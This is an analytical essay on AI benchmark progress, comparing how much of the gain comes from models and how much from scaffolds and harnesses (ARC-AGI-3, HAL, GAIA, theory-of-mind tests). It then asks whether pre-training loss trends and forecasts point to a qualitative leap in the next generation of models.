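The first figure comes from ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark, and the next two come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize then reworded the prompt to invite models to carry notes from one move to the next, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. It did not retest the six earlier models, which would have cost about $40,000. The new prompt probably explains little of the later rise, since Opus 4.8 still scored only 1.5%.

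The July scores are harder to compare. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize ran OpenAI's Sol through an older interface that lacked features available in Claude's interface. If it did, some of Opus 5's lead over Sol came from the interface. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) doesn't name the harness, and says ARC Prize had time to test the model only at High reasoning effort, not at Max. Still, the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months came mostly from better models.

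Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% because of the harness, although the two scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and total costs for all six levels.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
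| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

At maximum effort, the Provider Adapter added 36 points and cut the cost by a third. Astra also scored higher in the adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. But the adapter scores are all so close to 100% that we can't tell from them how much additional reasoning would help in the adapter on harder games.

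OpenAI had already found in July that the official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used a sixth as many output tokens.

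The Provider Adapter makes the same two changes. It gives Astra no hints about the games, so the gain comes from removing a handicap. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a common test for every developer's models, and thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. That is a reasonable test, but its scores understate what the same model can do in OpenAI's own products, which keep its reasoning.

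### Which of the two explains more?

OpenAI's test of Sol and ARC Prize's test of Astra can be combined into a small grid, with both models at maximum effort.

| Model | Reasoning discarded | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Replacing Sol with Astra adds 49 points in one harness and 60 in the other. Changing the harness adds 25 points for Sol and 36 for Astra. However, Sol's scores are for the public games and Astra's are for the semi-private ones. Sol did worse on the semi-private games in the official harness, so testing both models on those would probably make the difference between them larger. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, from The Next Web (TNW), points out that the popular comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% is misleading because it changes both the model and the harness.

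Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, give a formula for dividing up the differences in such a grid:

total variance = variance of the model averages + variance of the scaffold averages + interaction.

A model average is a model's mean score across all scaffolds, and a scaffold average is the mean score of all models in that scaffold. The interaction is the variation that remains because a scaffold helps some models more than others. In the grid above, the model accounts for 76% of the variance, the scaffold for 23% and the interaction for 1%.

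Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, the scaffold often matters at least as much as the model when the models are similarly capable. On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in the same standard scaffold. Moving Claude Opus 4.5 from that scaffold to Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points, from 45.9% to 55.4%.

The claim depends heavily on the models being comparable. If a study selects models because they score about the same, differences between them can't explain much of the variance in results. Nothing similar limits the choice of scaffolds, and including one bad scaffold is enough to make scaffolds look important. The claim may still be useful to a company choosing among the top few models, but it is weak evidence of how much model improvements have contributed to progress over several years.

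On ARC-AGI-3, whether the model or the harness matters more also depends strongly on which models and harnesses are compared. The Strands Agents developers, who make a software kit for building agents, claim that Opus 5 scored 99.95% in their harness, which provides a shell and file tools. If that figure is for comparable games, the harness added 70 points to Opus 5's official score, whereas replacing Opus 5 with Astra in the official harness added only 33. The claim comes from a vendor, and it is unclear which games it covers.

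A shell helps so much because the agent can write programs to solve the game. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, Astra wrote tools for specific games, including a maze solver and a program that modelled moving guards. Human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

In August 2026, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared a wider range of models and scaffolds, including 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. Their data came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which records the accuracy and cost of agents on benchmarks for coding, web browsing and science. HAL typically runs a model both in a general scaffold, where the model acts by writing Python code, and in a scaffold designed for the benchmark.

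In some cases, switching from the general scaffold to a specialised one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance usually falls tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving is worth about two years of progress. That comparison applies only to the best cases, and it depends on how badly the general scaffold suits the benchmark.

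The effect varied in size and direction. On ScienceAgentBench, a specialised scaffold that lets the model debug its own code consistently made the models more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, another specialised scaffold helped some models and hurt others. Model rankings changed a good deal between scaffolds on most of the benchmarks, though not on SciCode, a test of scientific programming.

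Gundlach and colleagues conclude that scaffolds explain more of the variance in their data than models do. They reached this result by regression, after converting scores to logits:

1. They predicted the score from the logarithm of the price and the benchmark. This explained about 52% of the variance, after an adjustment for the number of variables.
2. They added the identity of the model and recorded how much more it explained.
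3. They went back to the first step, added the identity of the scaffold instead, and recorded how much more that explained.

With price controlled for, adding the scaffold to the regression explained more of the differences in scores than adding the model did. But price depends partly on the model, because better models often cost more per token. Suppose each of three models costs three times as much to run as the one below it and scores one logit higher. Price then predicts the scores perfectly, so adding the model's identity explains nothing more, even though the model is responsible for every difference. The scaffold also affects price through the number of tokens it uses, so controlling for price can hide some of its effect too. The regression therefore shows only whether models or scaffolds differ more in what they achieve for a given price.

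The second problem is that most of the specialised scaffolds were used on only one benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues included the benchmark in the first step to avoid mistaking an easy benchmark for a good scaffold. The comparison is still uneven, because the regression can give a specialised scaffold whatever value best fits its one benchmark but must give a model the same value on all of them. If a model is excellent at coding and poor at browsing, the regression averages the two and treats the differences from that average as unexplained.

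Gundlach and colleagues call their post a first pass. Claude Opus carried out and reviewed the data analysis under their guidance, and they have published the code. The evidence that scaffolds can greatly change costs and rankings is stronger than the evidence that they matter more than models.

Some of the accuracy gaps on HAL also seem to come more from a scaffold that doesn't suit the task than from a model's lack of ability. Zhang and colleagues cite results from a small version of SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5 at medium effort scored 46% in SWE-agent, a coding scaffold, and 12% in the general scaffold, which few developers would choose for repairing software.

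### Three scaffolds and five models on GAIA

An experiment can avoid the gaps in leaderboard data by running every model in every scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) did this with five models, 139 questions and three attempts per question. Starace published the hypotheses and the plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

The experiment compared ReAct with two scaffolds that plan first. The planner-actor-rater scaffold uses separate calls to the same model for planning, acting and checking, and the rater can send an answer back for more work. In the planner-executor scaffold, the model writes a plan without using tools, then carries it out. The table shows accuracy on the harder of the two levels Starace tested, excluding attempts that failed because of a known software error.

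| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 points |

Opus, the strongest of the three Claude models, had the largest gap, although Starace had predicted that the scaffold would matter less for stronger models. On the easier questions, the gap did shrink as predicted, from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus. Starace concludes that the effect of the scaffold doesn't necessarily shrink as models improve.

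The Opus result depends on two features of the experiment, one of which is the software error. The error affected only Claude models, mostly in the two scaffolds with a planner. The gap for Opus is 28 points if the failed attempts are left out and 14 if they count as wrong answers. Neither figure is clearly right. Some of the failures occurred after the software removed old web addresses from a long history, so the affected attempts may have been harder than average. If so, leaving them out makes the planning scaffolds look better than they are, but counting them all as wrong penalises those scaffolds for a software fault.

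More importantly, the scaffolds did not have the same tools. ReAct had a web browser that the agent had to operate, while the two planning scaffolds both had web search and a text editor. Opus may have done badly in ReAct because of the browser rather than the way ReAct organises the work. Opus's scores in the two planning scaffolds were within about one point of each other. Haiku's differed by 26 points, Gemini's by 11, and Sonnet's and GPT-5.5's by about 4. When the tools are equal, the weakest model is the most sensitive to the scaffold and Opus is the least, which is much closer to Starace's original prediction.

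Starace also switched reasoning off for every model to control costs, although the plan had been to leave it on. A scaffold that makes a model write a plan may partly replace the reasoning the model would otherwise do. Medprompt's examples and reasoning steps similarly added less with o1-preview, which had been trained to reason, so the gaps on GAIA might be smaller with the models in their normal settings.

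The formula from Zhang and colleagues gives three different answers for this table, depending on which models and scaffolds are included. With all five models, the model accounts for 75% of the variance and the scaffold for 13%. Without Haiku, the remaining models are more alike, and the shares change to 24% for the model and 54% for the scaffold. Leaving out ReAct as well, so that the remaining scaffolds have equal tools, changes the shares to 62% for the model and 7% for the scaffold. The interaction between model and scaffold accounts for the rest each time. A claim that the model or the scaffold matters more therefore means little unless it specifies which models and scaffolds were compared.

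Larger comparisons of coding agents suggest that the model matters more, at least among scaffolds that all work properly. In Liu and Han's study, changing the model affected twice as many outcomes as changing the scaffold. But those models differed a good deal in strength, so the study doesn't show which matters more when models are equally able.

### Can a scaffold replace a stronger model?

At best, a scaffold lifts a cheap model to the level of an expensive one. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI4AI at Test-Time* by having strong models write scaffolds for weaker ones. They used questions from four tests of theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people know, believe and want. For example, a model might have to say where a character will look for an object that someone moved while she was out of the room.

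Qian and colleagues had five models each write scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini and for the stronger Gemini-3.5-flash. Each of the five saw 5% of the questions, with answers, and could test and revise its scaffolds on them. It could put anything into a scaffold, including ordinary programs that answer questions without calling the model the scaffold was written for. The researchers then ran the finished scaffolds on 3,900 questions.

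| Model that answers | Alone | Average with scaffold | Gain in points | Gain in logits | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.8% | 75.0% | 26.2 | 1.15 | 51% |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 76.1% | 87.1% | 11.0 | 0.75 | 46% |

With a scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini almost matched Gemini-3.5-flash without one, and did much better than the full-size GPT-5.4, which scored 61.9% without a scaffold. The comparison is fair for a company that can build a scaffold but can't afford the larger model. But when GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-flash both have scaffolds, Gemini still leads by 12 points.

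The weaker model gained more than twice as many percentage points as the stronger one, but only about one and a half times as much in logits, and the scaffolds removed a similar share of each model's errors. Part of the weaker model's larger gain therefore comes from having started further from 100%.

The gains also varied by test. For Gemini, 96% of the gain came from BigToM, a test with two possible answers to each question, where its score rose from 49% to 92%. Its average on the other three tests rose by less than a point, and every model that wrote scaffolds for it lowered its score on at least one test. GPT-5.4-mini improved by an average of 23 points on those three. This fits Qian and colleagues' view that scaffolds help a model where it still makes avoidable mistakes and can hurt its performance where it already does well.

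But a large part of the improvement came from the scaffolds' code and fixed rules rather than from the weaker models. In the GPT-5.4-mini scaffolds that recorded how each question was answered, code and rules answered about 94% of the BigToM questions. In one run, they answered essentially all the questions on all four tests and scored 87.9%. The strong model had turned its understanding of the tests into a program, which works only when the questions follow a regular pattern.

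The scores without a scaffold may also be too low. Both models scored about 50% on BigToM, no better than guessing, and GPT-5.4-mini scored only 41% on another two-choice test. Misread or badly formatted answers probably contributed, since every scaffold for GPT-5.4-mini included rules for reading its answers. Some of the gain would then come from correcting the format, as with the poorly connected agents described earlier.

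The scaffolds varied in quality too. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 87.5% with scaffolds written by GPT-5.5 and 56.3% with those written by Grok-0.1. When Opus 4.7 wrote the scaffolds, more reasoning effort raised the average from 71.1% to 85.6%. But GPT-5.4-mini also gained 17 to 22 points from scaffolds it wrote itself, so a stronger model wasn't essential.

A scaffold designed by people brought the two models almost level, at 93.9% for GPT-5.4-mini and 94.1% for Gemini, so the choice between them hardly mattered on these tests. This probably won't hold for open-ended work, where nobody can write most of the solution into the scaffold in advance.

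### Do better models make scaffolds redundant?

Many scaffolds compensate for a weakness, such as poor planning or a tendency to forget instructions. If the next model doesn't have that weakness, the extra software becomes unnecessary and may even do harm. Qian and colleagues' results and the shrinking advantage of elaborate scaffolds in bug repair both fit this account.

ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of visual puzzles, provides another example. In early 2026, Johan Land led with 72.9%, using a scaffold around existing commercial models, reportedly mostly GPT-5.2. Within days, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think passed it with 84.6%. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%, according to ARC Prize. Land's scaffold had still given people a better score before a stronger model was available. Deep Think also uses extra inference compute on hard problems, so its win was not simply a bare model beating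 a scaffold.

Zhang and colleagues disagree that models will outgrow their scaffolds. They argue that a model can respond only to the information its scaffold gives it, and that a better model cannot make up for missing feedback. They also note that Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code as its models improved, but did not remove them. They are right in the extreme case, since no model can fix a failing test if nothing shows that the test failed. But better models can evidently make up for part of what a scaffold leaves out. The Standard harness on ARC-AGI-3 also withheld useful information, yet scores with it rose from under 1% to 62.7% with newer models.

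Whether part of a scaffold becomes redundant probably depends on what it provides. A fixed procedure for planning or checking helps only until the model can do the same unprompted. Access to a shell, stored files or the model's earlier reasoning should stay useful, because it can supply information that the weights can't contain, such as the result of a command the agent hasn't run yet. In the successful ARC-AGI-3 runs with a shell, the scaffold provided general tools and the model wrote the specialised ones. Gundlach and colleagues consider a future in which models build whatever tools they need, but think scaffolds are more likely to stay as important as they are now or become more important.

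### Do stronger models make better use of scaffolds?

Stronger models can also benefit more from the same software, because they choose better actions and make better use of the results. On ARC-AGI-3, keeping the reasoning added more points for Astra than for Sol. Astra gained 96% of the improvement that was still possible, compared with 29% for Sol. Old reasoning is presumably more useful when it is correct. In the experiments on writing whole programs described earlier, only the newest models consistently benefited from a full-featured scaffold.

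Starace's results are also often consistent with this account. Opus gained 28 points from the planner-actor-rater scaffold and Haiku gained 19, but both also switched from a browser to a search tool, so the difference doesn't show that Opus made better use of planning. Comparing the two planning scaffolds is more informative because they use the same tools. Haiku scored about 26 points lower with planner-executor than with planner-actor-rater. A weak model may do worse when it has to follow its own bad plan than when it gets another chance to revise it.

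These results are compatible with the evidence that scaffolds become redundant, because the two effects apply to different tasks. A strong model gains little from a scaffold on problems it can already solve, but on problems that are still hard it may make better use of tools and memory than a weaker model would. As a benchmark gets easier for the best models, the same scaffold can therefore go from helping strong models most to helping weak models most.

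If scaffolds mainly help cheap models, small companies can compete by writing good software around those models. Gundlach and colleagues think small companies are more likely to struggle to compete, partly because scaffolds may help expensive models more and partly because developing scaffolds will take more and more compute. They present this as speculation, and their data don't show how scaffolds have changed over time.

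### Models trained inside their own scaffold

The model and the scaffold may also become impossible to separate. A developer can use reinforcement learning to reward a model for completing tasks inside the developer's own scaffold, and then adapt the scaffold to the new model. The model learns the scaffold's tool names, the format of its error messages and the way it shortens old history. Some of what the model learned then no longer applies when it is moved to another scaffold.

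OpenAI confirms part of this for its own models, which it trains with their earlier reasoning still in the conversation. ChatGPT and Codex run them the same way, so a harness that discards the reasoning creates conditions unlike those in training. This mismatch may explain some of the 36 points that Astra lost in the Standard harness, but it's unclear how much, because any player would find it harder to learn a game while repeatedly forgetting its conclusions.

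Some evidence also suggests that Claude models and Claude Code work especially well together. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, Gundlach and colleagues found that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code. They suggest joint training as a possible reason but say they can't demonstrate it. Claude Code could also just be a better scaffold for this benchmark. Telling these explanations apart would require running other companies' models in Claude Code to see whether they improve as much.

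The necessary comparison has at least four cells. Let A and B be models from two developers, and a and b the scaffolds of those developers. The advantage of a matching pair is

(score of A in a − score of A in b) − (score of B in a − score of B in b).

If scaffold a is better for both models, their gains from it at least partly cancel out. If each model does best in its own scaffold, the matching advantage is positive. For example, suppose A scores 70% in a and 60% in b, while B scores 65% in a and 60% in b. Scaffold a adds ten points for A and five for B, so the matching advantage is the difference between them, five points.

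Existing tests suggest this advantage is often small. METR found no clear benefit from running Claude in Claude Code or GPT-5 in Codex. Qian and colleagues compared scaffolds that models wrote in Cursor with scaffolds the same models wrote in their developers' own coding products. Those written in the developers' products scored 1.3 points higher on average, which could easily be chance. For Opus 4.7, Claude Code was worse than Cursor at low reasoning effort and three to five points better at higher levels. These scores measure how well the models wrote scaffolds for another model, so they are only indirect evidence about ordinary use.

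Joint training could still make outside scaffolds less competitive. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a company without access to a model's weights may see its product get worse when a new version of the model comes out. Even if this doesn't happen, joint training makes the release record harder to interpret. When a developer updates the weights, prompt and tools together, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to the improvement unless they can still run the old model in the new scaffold and the new model in the old one.

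## Will the next generation be a qualitative leap?

The next generation of models could be a leap in at least three senses. A new model could score well above the existing trend, often complete a task that earlier models never completed, or have a new kind of ability, as when language models first learned a task from a few examples in a prompt. A model can be a leap in one of these senses without being one in the others.

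### Jumps above the trend

Whether a score is above the trend depends on which trend is used. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. In December 2024, o1 scored 142.7, 6 points more than o1-mini had scored three months earlier. That gain equals a year of progress at the slower rate, or about five months at the faster one.

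In another analysis, Epoch AI found no change in the pace of progress on one of its four measures, which is based on the programming benchmark WeirdML V2. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that setup, so progress may have sped up mainly on the kinds of tasks developers were training for.

The size of a step also depends on how often companies release models. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released 44 major models between January and 18 November 2026, almost one a week, and 14 of them came from OpenAI, according to Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026). If a year's 14-point gain were spread equally over 14 models, each would be one point better than the last and few users would notice, but the same gain in one annual release would look like a leap. Many of OpenAI's 14 models were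 cheaper variants, so the steps between its flagships were larger than one point.

### How steady progress produces sudden success

Small gains in reliability compound over long tasks, as in the earlier 20-step examples. If a task has 50 independent steps, an agent that gets each one right 90% of the time completes the task in about 0.5% of attempts. At 95% per step it completes 8%, and at 99% it completes 60%. Even if the agent improved at a constant pace, a user would see it go from almost always failing the task to usually completing it.

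The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on a simulated network attack with 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later checkpoint did so in 6 of 10.

These results may be closer together than they appear. If all the steps were equally hard and an attempt ended at the first failure, an agent that averaged 16 steps would be about 95.3% reliable per step and would finish about a fifth of its attempts. Finishing 3 attempts in 10 would require 96.3% reliability, and finishing 6 in 10 would require 98.4%. Real steps are not equally hard, and one difficult step can stop an agent every time, so this is only a rough guide to how much the models differ.

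Ten attempts are also very few, and chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as 3 versus 6 successes about 37% of the time. If the difference is real, it probably came from further training, since two checkpoints of one model presumably share a base. In that case, a task can become feasible without a new base model.

### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, started a long dispute. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For instance, the smaller versions of GPT-3 hardly ever added three-digit numbers correctly, while the largest usually did. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) gives an earlier example. GPT-2, a scaled-up version of the first GPT with about ten times the parameters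 and data, could write long coherent passages.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness often comes from the scoring. Most of the claimed examples used tests that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. On such tests, an answer with several digits is like the 50-step task because every digit has to be right. When they gave partial credit and used enough test questions to detect rare successes, the same models improved smoothly.

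All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the sharp curves, but they still matter. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account, so for some tasks the all-or-nothing score is the right one to use. Partial credit also helps forecasters only if they already know which task to watch and how to score partial success on it.

Some jumps remain even when the scoring changes. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that models stayed at the level of random guessing on some tests until their pre-training loss fell below a certain value, even with scores that gave partial credit. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026) proposes that before a network can do certain tasks, its attention (the part that determines how much each earlier token affects the next one) must learn which tokens to focus on. On this account, the timing of that step in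 training is partly random, and the improvement is abrupt. It can therefore be hard to predict when a particular ability will appear, even if overall loss is very predictable.

### What OpenAI's loss figures add

In November 2026, OpenAI published evidence on this question from its own models. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that progress in pre-training is the key to understanding progress in AI. He measures this progress by log-perplexity, another name for the pre-training loss. The table gives the log-perplexity levels at which OpenAI saw new abilities, as listed in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, and converts each into the probability a model typically assigns to the right next token.

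| Model or level | Loss | Probability of the right token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful chains of thought |
| Later models | below 0.80 | above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for over a year. According to Pachocki, major results began only after an upgrade to a model with a loss of about 0.76. He expects further abilities to appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

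The table lists what people noticed afterwards, so it can't show that a given loss brings a given ability. When OpenAI published the figures, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. A forecaster can use the series to predict when a model will reach a loss of 0.70, but not what that model will be able to do.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) raises the stronger objection that loss depends only on pre-training, so it does not measure anything that reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and writes on its behalf. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the figures he uses, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the ECI.

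| Model | Pre-training loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

These are some of the best public figures for separating the effect of a new base from that of further training. The nearly identical losses of GPT-4o and o1 also make it more likely that they share a base, though two different bases could have the same loss. If they do share one, reasoning training and longer answers added 15.5 points between GPT-4o and o1. GPT-4.5's much larger base came with a gain of 10 points. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

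Pachocki acknowledges that loss does not reflect such gains, according to Mint's *Explained*. Low loss may make some abilities possible, but post-training and the scaffold determine how many a user sees.

### What people expected of GPT-5

Earlier predictions about GPT-5 can now be compared with the model OpenAI released. The most extreme came from Siqi Chen, a technology entrepreneur, who wrote in March 2023 that he had been told GPT-5 would finish training that December and that OpenAI expected it to be artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and did not claim it was AGI.

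Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more measured in a March 2024 podcast interview, where he predicted that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. METR's time horizons, quoted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), suggest he was right about the overall improvement, at least for programming. The 50% time horizon was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. That is an eightfold increase followed by a 45-fold one, though the comparison starts from GPT-3.5 rather than GPT-3.

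But people didn't get this improvement all at once. The horizon had already reached 40 minutes with o1. By the time GPT-5 came out, people had had o3, OpenAI's best model until then, for 16 weeks. o3 scored 147.1 on the ECI and GPT-5 scored 150, a gain of about 3 points, compared with the 4.3 expected from the trend of 14 points a year. GPT-5 was therefore a very large advance over GPT-4 but a slightly smaller one than usual over o3.

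The product's design may also have hidden some of the advance. OpenAI released GPT-5 as a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. Users whose questions went to the fast model could easily have missed what the reasoning model could do.

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said in June 2024 that the next generation would have PhD-level intelligence for specific tasks in about a year and a half. Three months later, OpenAI reported that o1 outscored experts with PhDs on GPQA Diamond. On exam questions, then, models reached that level sooner than she predicted, and without the much larger model people were waiting for. The result is much weaker evidence of PhD-level ability in research work.

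Gary Marcus did well on timing. Early in 2024 he predicted that the year would bring either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one, and GPT-5 was not released that year. For 2025, he thought there might still be no model that people agreed was a huge leap across the board. He expected models like o1 that would be very good where developers could generate training data and only slightly better elsewhere. This describes the reception of GPT-5 and the uneven gains from reasoning training fairly well, but it is a poor summary of the overall progress since GPT-4, given the change in time horizons.

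Both sides were mostly waiting for a much larger model. Epoch AI thinks one did arrive, because GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build GPT-5. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index, but o1 had scored higher still two months earlier. Aschenbrenner came closest to predicting how models would improve. He expected large gains from "unhobbling", or teaching models to use what they already knew.

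### Why the next step could be large

Pre-training has recently begun to improve much faster, at least at OpenAI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for METR. The figures cover 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If the new rate continued, it would take five or six months for the loss to fall from 0.76 to the range where Pachocki expects new abilities.

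In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the series as showing little change in pre-training from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5, and a very large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. An unreleased internal model is better still. The improvement started with GPT-5.3, which complicates the report that GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's first new base in over a year. Some of the gain attributed to post-training in the comparison of GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 may therefore have come from an earlier base. But further pre-training of an old base could also lower the loss, so the series doesn't show when OpenAI trained a new base from scratch.

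The exact size of the acceleration is uncertain. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the sample is small and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer produces longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, which would make progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o look smaller than it was. That could exaggerate the contrast with 2026, but it would not explain the steep fall among the newer models unless the tokenizer changed again. A larger share of code in the training data might explain that fall, because the test consists entirely of code.

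Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures to confirm that pre-training kept improving while most people focused on reasoning and scaffolds. He also wants to see loss plotted against training compute. Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

There seems to be room for larger training runs. According to IT之家, Kaplan said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. Outsiders estimate that GPT-4 took about a fifth of 10^26. If Greenblatt's guess of 10^27 for Mythos is right, that model is a big exception. Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that developers were adding computing capacity faster than they were enlarging their training runs, so large runs could "come back with a vengeance". Chip purchases have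 continued to grow. According to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November 2026, about twice the figure a year earlier, and forecast $130 billion for the next quarter.

Developers also need the right hardware to serve a large model, which runs most cheaply when it fits in the memory of one group of tightly connected chips. Nvidia's older groups had 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes of memory, while the newer ones have 14 to 20. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, predicted that OpenAI would therefore have to keep a fairly small flagship until mid to late 2026. The prediction has held up quite well. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI serves on the newer systems, arrived in April at twice the price of GPT-5.4, and GPT-6 Astra followed in September.

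Another argument is that developers had only begun to combine large bases with mature post-training. In Kaplan's figures, going from GPT-4o to o3 added 22 points with almost no change in loss. Adding 22 points to GPT-4.5's score gives 159. GPT-5.5, which had a similar loss to GPT-4.5 and much better post-training, scored 158.6 on the public ECI. This comparison is rough, because Kaplan's index isn't identical to the public ECI and OpenAI had another year to improve its methods, but it gives no sign that the gains from larger bases and better post-training multiply each other. Large steps would have to come from further progress on both.

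AI may also be speeding up that progress. METR spent eleven weeks studying research at Anthropic, with access to confidential material. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's main finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. According to stol.it's *KI macht sich selber besser*, METR thinks AI may be responsible for 80% of the acceleration but calls this figure uncertain. The article also reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

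Much of this depends on models outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz says that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos followed by the old rate of progress, and that the case for a lasting acceleration comes from including unreleased models. Anthropic also had parts of the report redacted. If the pace has doubled, six months now bring as much progress as a year used to, so a model that only keeps up with the new pace can look like a leap compared with the old trend.

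### Why it could be smaller than the forecasts

The most direct evidence against the boldest forecasts comes from AI companies' own work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examines data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their staff give to AI. From June to October 2026, the length of task that models could handle with 80% reliability inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark, while real work is messier.

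METR's measurements were already uncertain before the latest models. Lee points out that Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours had an interval from 5 to 66 hours, so its apparent jump could be a statistical artefact. By November 2026, METR had titled an update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026).

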